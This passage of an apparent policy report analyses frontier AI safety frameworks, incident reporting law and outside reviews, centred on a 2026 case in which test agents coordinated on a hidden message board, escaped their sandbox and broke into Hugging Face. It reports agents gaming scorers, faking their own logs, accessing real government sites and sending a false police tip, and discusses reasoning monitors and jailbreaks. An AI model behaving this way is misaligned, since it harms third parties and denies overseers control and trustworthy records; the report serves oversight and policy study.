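The ranking is less robust than the finding that scores are generally low. Averaging the three groups other than governance puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and moves G42 from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. No choice of weights would lift any company above 50%, because none reached that score in any group.

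Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This is understandable when nobody knows what would work, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

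A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. It would combine, for example, Amazon's security measures, G42's risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group and NVIDIA's safety drills. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt such practices now, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

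The 54% figure reflects what companies have committed to in writing, which is easier than carrying it out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that the study treats as leading in capability. A company without a frontier model can easily promise a great deal, since it may never have to act on the promise.

### Frameworks that changed during and after the scoring

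xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks while the scoring was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. In February 2025, xAI's draft promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in certain emergencies. The August version dropped the first promise and turned the second into something the company "may" do. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Its threshold for AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and the new version mentions only a substantial acceleration.

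Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its pause pledge in a February 2026 policy rewrite. The scoring had already closed, so Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer in force. Version 2.2 scored 100% for requiring evaluations both at fixed intervals and after increases in compute, but the current policy has no compute trigger. Losing that trigger would hardly change the combined score, because Naver has a similar rule that scored 90%.

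Other scores may also be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, so a developer can cover more risks while committing to less on each.

### The AI Safety Index

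The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades developers' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included model reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

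| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
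| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's average was 2.28, and C+ appears to begin at 2.3, so a slightly more lenient reviewer could have kept it at C+. The low grades for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, are harder to dismiss because no company scored above D+.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

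The earlier pledges to halt development were not especially strong. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on this measure in the SaferAI study, with only 50% each. OpenAI did not address withdrawing a model already in use, and xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and that none has promised to go first.

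### Do graders reward long documents and their own opinions?

The scores partly reward companies for writing more. Amazon earned the top score for protecting model weights partly because it wrote nearly three pages of details, such as named encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues concede that they checked whether a framework describes a process but could not check whether the process is any good. A company could therefore score well for having a threshold even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

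The graders took their 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI paper that three of the study's six authors helped write. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 with its framework, which came third. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include whether a company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company might decline to sign that statement for reasons unrelated to how carefully it tests its models.

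SaferAI's best defence against criticism is that anyone can check its work. It published a score, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement for all 780 pairs of company and criterion, with supporting quotations from the frameworks, so a critic can dispute one judgement without rejecting the whole study. SaferAI also penalises vague wording, which limits the reward for length because a long list of things a company "may" do adds little to its score. The combined score of 54% is based entirely on provisions that companies wrote themselves, so it doesn't depend on what SaferAI thinks they could achieve.

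Some individual scores look open to dispute. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical limit on how often its safeguards may fail, yet xAI's limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions looks like one. The graders may have counted it as a measure of the model's risk rather than of its safeguards.

SaferAI and the institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI first for their frameworks, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute's four indicators in that domain have the same names as SaferAI's four groups. Their disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind is more informative. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, while the institute, which also considers research and testing, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

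Scores like these can show whether a framework is clear and complete and whether it has become weaker, but not whether staff follow it. xAI promised to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI published the final framework a month after releasing the model, without those thresholds. A company could also have careful internal practices and say little about them.

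A high score also does not show that anyone is safer. Bengio and colleagues judged in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that there is still little evidence of how well risk management practices work in the real world. One reason is that incident reporting and monitoring are too sparse to show how consistently companies apply these practices or how much the practices reduce harm, and grading more documents would not provide that information.

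### How much a model report lets a reader check

Model reports reveal more about a company's conduct than its framework does, because they describe tests the company has run. SaferAI left them out of its scoring because their depth varies so much, even between models from the same company. The detail can vary just as much within a single report.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, covers a coding model that was the first OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. The system card explains the three kinds of hacking test behind that decision and lists the result of each of 15 simulated attacks. The model passed 12 of them, or 80%, against 53% for its predecessor. But a pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the model got lucky or can succeed reliably.

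OpenAI also disclosed enough for readers to question its conclusion. It judged the remaining risk acceptable mainly because universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, would be hard to find. Yet its own testers had found six complete ones while attacking an important filter. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, and it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI also listed account monitoring among its reasons, and could reply that this would catch an account that kept trying.

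OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and relied on substitutes. It named one, TerminalBench, but gave no score. Within days, this gap was at the centre of a public dispute about whether the company had broken the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. SB 53, which makes such commitments enforceable, had been in effect for less than six weeks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

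OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model rated High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For cyberattack, those risks include what the model itself might do inside OpenAI, such as sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against such misalignment whenever a model is rated High for cyberattack. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model in question lacked.

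OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied to any internal deployment of a High cyber model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found the wording unambiguous and thought the company was avoiding an admission that it had not followed its plan. A LessWrong post from before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supports both views a little. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use as a consequence of High cyber ability, without mentioning autonomy, but added the word "probably".

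The choice between these readings probably decides the case, because OpenAI did not claim to have adequate safeguards in place. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for internal deployment. However, it thought the results suggested that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

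Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI's report mentions "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the hacking tests, and the American government's testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. These results came from cyber tasks, so they don't prove autonomy in the broader sense OpenAI had in mind. But OpenAI had published no threshold for that broader autonomy, so nobody outside the company could tell what results would prove it.

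OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed that it did. It could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy either, but in that case it relied on the lack of evidence and assumed the model did not have it. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have required safeguards the company had not finished building.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state sued, a court might interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But it might also hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. Stelling and colleagues note that the law also doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

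OpenAI could have avoided much of this by amending its framework before the launch, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it used a note in the report accompanying the model to explain what it had meant. If such a note is enough, a developer can put off deciding what a promise requires until the promise becomes inconvenient. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the affair was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of developers.

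The dispute arose even though SaferAI had rated OpenAI's provisions on loss of control the best of the twelve. They scored only 30%, and SaferAI had noted that they described how a safe model should behave without giving measurable thresholds. The same safeguards came into question again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts doubted that the company had properly put them in place for large-scale internal use.

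## The incidents of 2026 and what the reporting rules caught

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI told the public and the European authorities about the break-in. California officials decided that state law had not required a report.

### Who knew what, and when

The problems began during training in May 2026, two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on a message board and reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team saw signs of both in May. The leaders who handled an outage in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its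 tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents rebuild the message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
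| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood that its own models were responsible. OpenAI discovered its models' role nine days after the intrusion and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

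OpenAI's account changed over the summer. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), a law firm's note from July, records the company's position that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure and had not foreseen that its agents would act this way. That may be true of the break-in itself, but it leaves out the team that had seen the warning signs in May. The public learned about this only in late August. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

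OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour.

### What METR's investigators found

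OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined even though they had recognised it was outside their task.

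METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Early reports had said the agents were stealing the test's answers, so a single short report filed in July would probably have given the wrong motive, and California's law would not have required OpenAI to correct it.

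METR also found that agents had tried to alter or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked commands, all on a small scale. Such tampering is a problem for any reporting rule, because a developer's logs are usually the main evidence of what happened.

The investigation reveals much less about OpenAI's own conduct. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the warnings in May, the company's response and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

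### Why California received no report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the clause on models that deceive their developer could still have applied.

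In July, Arnold and Llerena examined that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, but might equally have used every means available to solve the task. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and this one measured hacking ability. KQED, however, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The hardest element to prove was that the event demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

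METR's findings, published more than two weeks after Snow spoke, strengthen the case for deception. Agents that fake their own records are hiding something, even if they meant to fool the scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is possible, which makes it harder to argue that the event is irrelevant to catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct, but this incident may still have met the deception clause.

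The stricter deadlines in the New York and Illinois laws would not have helped even if those laws had been in force, because both use California's definition.

### Whether Europe's rules applied

OpenAI notified the European AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules.

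Küsters, of the think tank cep, relies on two provisions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Article 55, which contains the reporting duty, applies to companies that have placed a model with systemic risk on the market. The model that led the attack was for internal use only, and OpenAI was running an internal test.

MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and the agents attacked a real company. But real-world testing normally means a trial that was planned to take place in the real world, and OpenAI had planned a closed one.

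Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI had a reporting duty for it. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, the company would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That period would have ended on 25 July if it began when OpenAI made the connection.

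This second argument would fail if an internal model had acted alone. Such a case is quite likely, because developers tend to use their most capable models internally before selling them. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so in July it had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation.

A second OpenAI incident raised the same doubts. Outside researchers found that the company's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* records that OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and sent the Commission an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was prompt. Nobody has said which duty it was meant to fulfil. The agents had stolen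 nothing and done no measurable harm, so the event fits none of the Code's categories well.

### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check the transcripts of its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar case at about the same time.

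By October, Anthropic had found more incidents in its review. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Another model, Mythos 5, requested an access token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the fee. OpenAI had confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

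In another of Anthropic's tests, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

| Event in 2026 | Who discovered it | Public disclosure | Delay | Duty to report |
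|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days | California: none, according to officials. EU: disputed |
| OpenAI agents occupy a German wiki, from May | Outside researchers | September | More than 3 months | California: none. EU: unclear, but OpenAI filed a report |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic | 30 July | At least 3 months | California: none. EU: depends partly on whether the models were on the market |
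| Anthropic model files visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | October | More than 4 months for the earliest | None apparent |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip, 18 July | Anthropic; the police had marked the tip as spam | October | More than 10 weeks | None apparent |

The Hugging Face breach became public fastest because the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and chose to announce it. When nobody affected reported a problem, disclosure took months. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no reason to suspect that a piece of spam came from an AI developer's test.

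Anthropic began reviewing past incidents in July, but its model was still submitting visa forms in August. The company has since dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted the tools its models use to reach the internet.

At least four of the five events in the table happened during testing, and none is known to have physically injured anyone. California's rules mostly apply only when someone is injured, and the European duty arguably applies only to models on the market, so both regimes are weakest for the kind of incident that occurred in 2026. Anthropic found its own cases, but only after a competitor's embarrassing incident prompted it to look.

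### How common such incidents are

None of this shows how often frontier models behave this way. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no similar incidents, but warned that this did not mean none had occurred. Meta disclosed an incident within weeks.

Comparing companies by their disclosures can be badly misleading. Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks, and 100 agents escape their test environment at each company. One developer checks every transcript and discloses all 100 cases. The other checks a random 1% and can expect to find one. The first developer would look a hundred times worse because it checked more transcripts.

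METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal information to the report. The incidents show that the problem extended beyond one company before the summer. The count isn't a rate, because it doesn't account for how many tasks the agents performed, and it groups fabricated results with escapes from test environments.

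The July breach also provides little information about the products that customers use. In an evaluation after the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The company designed that evaluation itself, but the result means that stripped-down test models are not a safe guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

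In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search public sources for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. They use public sources partly because evaluations may provoke behaviour that never occurs in real settings. However, these sources contain only what somebody noticed and chose to post.

A regulator could estimate the incident rate if developers reported both the number of incidents and the number of agent runs they checked, but the American incident forms don't ask for either figure.

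### GovAI's seven recommendations

In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from September 2026, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements. The brief recommends seven changes:

- Require reports of near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
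- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

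California needs the near-miss rule most. Its law already covers models that a company uses only internally, but it usually requires a report only after somebody has been hurt. Europe has a broader list of harms, so its main gap is the doubt about whether its rules cover models that are not yet on the market. Küsters suggests the Commission could settle this through the Code of Practice or guidance on Article 55.

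A rule requiring companies to report near misses might have alerted California before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chronology dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. If the company had discovered it that day and had been required to report it within 15 days, California would have received the report by 10 June, a month before the attack. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have received the report by 29 May.

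This assumes that the people who saw the warning signs would have recognised them as reportable and told whoever files the reports. At OpenAI, the information did not even reach the leaders of the July response. A legal duty might still have helped by giving the company a reason to set up clear channels. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

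Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until four days after the announcement. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier that traced them to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called the company during the attack. But agents that steal credentials and alter their records might also remove an identifier, so it would have to be tamper-proof.

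### Narrower and broader proposals

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California for a narrower change, which would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Developers would have to monitor such models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

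The monitoring duty is the best part of this proposal. A duty to report, on its own, rewards a company for not looking, since it can't report what it never finds. The definition is weaker because it follows one past event too closely. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the German wiki, the visa forms or the false police tip, none of which clearly put confidential information at risk. It also might not cover the May message board, which was inside OpenAI's own systems.

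Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on how much officials could learn from an event. They suggest reporting any event that is unexpected, indicates advanced ability in fields such as biology or cyberattack, or involves a failure of safety or security measures. That would cover nearly every case in the table. It would also leave companies guessing about what counts as unexpected, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to refine the rules as they learn.

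The federal government took up incident reporting in October, after Anthropic's disclosures. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. These steps created an expectation but not a statute. Tam, in *United States*, noted in November that several bills in Congress that would require reporting had not yet become law.

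Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft borrows language from California's laws and would override some state rules on incident reporting. One federal agency could then compare reports from every company. But if Congress adopted California's definition of an incident, a breach like the one in July could go unreported nationwide, and states could lose the power to set a broader rule.

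### Too many reports

The main practical objection to near-miss reporting is that it could generate too many reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. This definition might cover a large share of the mistakes made by an agent with internet access.

Küsters raises a related problem with monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote openly that their actions were illegitimate, but such statements are hard to use when they are scattered across millions of transcripts. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. If that million included ten real escapes and the monitor caught them all, only about 1% of its alerts would be genuine. A small state office that received every alert could easily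 miss the real escapes.

Developers should therefore report confirmed events rather than alerts, and how quickly they report should depend on what the agent did. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice where speed matters, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, in combined and anonymous form. Unauthorised access to somebody else's systems would then justify immediate notice, while an agent's faked test result might appear only in a quarterly count.

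A quarterly count would have come too late to act on the May warnings, because the agents attacked Hugging Face within seven weeks. Reporting rules would have to treat unauthorised internet access during a supposedly isolated test as urgent, even if no outsider has been harmed yet.

### Liability and confidentiality

A company that reports a break-in by its own agents creates evidence against itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had intentionally done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably be a criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. OpenAI did not intend the attack, which may matter a great deal in court, but its lawyers would still have reason to be wary of filing a candid report.

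IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. If the liability protection covered the incident as well as the report, Hugging Face might lose the right to claim compensation for an attack it did nothing to cause. A better rule would limit how others can use the report in court and leave the victim free to prove its case with other evidence.

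The fear of discouraging disclosure also affects outside investigators. METR acknowledges that it considered this risk when negotiating the text of its report with OpenAI and that the risk influenced some judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. Investigators have a reason to be tactful when companies can refuse them access. A legal duty to grant access would reduce that pressure.

Confidentiality is easier to manage, because officials and the public need different details. In October, Anthropic told the affected agencies and the White House what had happened. At the agencies' request, it left their names out of its public report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the report still described the kind of mistake the models had made.

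Too much secrecy also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach because the discussion was public. They also criticise state laws that limit officials' ability to share what they learn about internal models, since the federal government usually handles national security threats. The EU's AI Act at least lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

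### What other industries do

Aviation is the usual model. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, attributes much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents. Küsters adds that independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as flights by certified aircraft. By that standard, OpenAI's breach would have qualified for investigation even though the model was not on the market.

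Airlines and regulators also learn from events in which nobody was hurt. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which encourages candour because NASA does not regulate or punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. In California, an emergency office collects AI incident reports and the Attorney General brings enforcement cases, so the state already partly separates reporting from enforcement.

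Most of the lessons from these industries support combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024) reached that view two years before the breach in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, after studying existing reporting systems. Mandatory reporting ensures that authorities hear about the worst events, while a voluntary channel can collect more ambiguous reports, such as an engineer's worry about messages that agents should not be exchanging.

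The comparison with aviation has limits. An airline knows how many flights it operates, and investigators can usually identify the aircraft. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack, and the agents faked some of their records. Investigators of AI incidents also depend far more on the developer, which controls the model, the logs and the training data. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

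Aviation-style rules for developers would also miss systems that no developer monitors. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The worm was a demonstration, but if criminals released one, the model's developer might have no logs and not know about the attack. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. The first useful report of such an attack is likely to come from a victim, as it did in July.

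## Outside review, audits and enforcement

Many outside checks on frontier developers still depend on the developer's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the attack on Hugging Face, for example, but it could have refused. Outside checks also have different purposes. A reviewer judges whether a company's argument that its risks are low is convincing, while an auditor judges whether the company followed its procedures. A public authority can investigate a suspected breach of the law and seek a penalty. A company could pass an audit with a poor safety argument, or have a good argument and still break the law by publishing it late.

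### METR's review of a 16-person survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

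METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains why the survey could establish so little. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's opening told staff that the company would use it to rule ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards, in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

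Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them, but not the others, to clarify what they meant. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the crucial question, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short of the threshold. METR expected the company to correct its report.

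METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on Anthropic's evidence. Such a record of use isn't available before a model's release. With only the original Risk Report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion.

It also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still accelerate enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

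### The November assessment of Anthropic's research

Six months later, METR concluded that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the 11-week investigation, which was based on internal data and staff interviews. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

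80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's wider estimate of the overall acceleration, which is about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, so the company could be above or below it.

The staff's own reports are weaker evidence. Staff using the most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned in May that people judge this kind of effect poorly. A twelvefold gain is also hard to reconcile with a twofold increase in the pace of progress, unless much of the extra work mattered little. In addition, staff had used the newest model for only part of the year that METR was measuring.

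Anthropic's August Risk Report concluded that models up to 15 July had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic plans to strengthen security and monitor its internal AI development more closely once the threshold is reached, but METR's opinion does not oblige it to do so.

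The finding is also in tension with the system card for Opus 5.5. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI and said METR's testing of the model was consistent with that conclusion. But testing one model cannot show how quickly a company is progressing. For the November assessment, METR also had data on stronger, unreleased models.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted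 that removing them made METR's work harder to verify.

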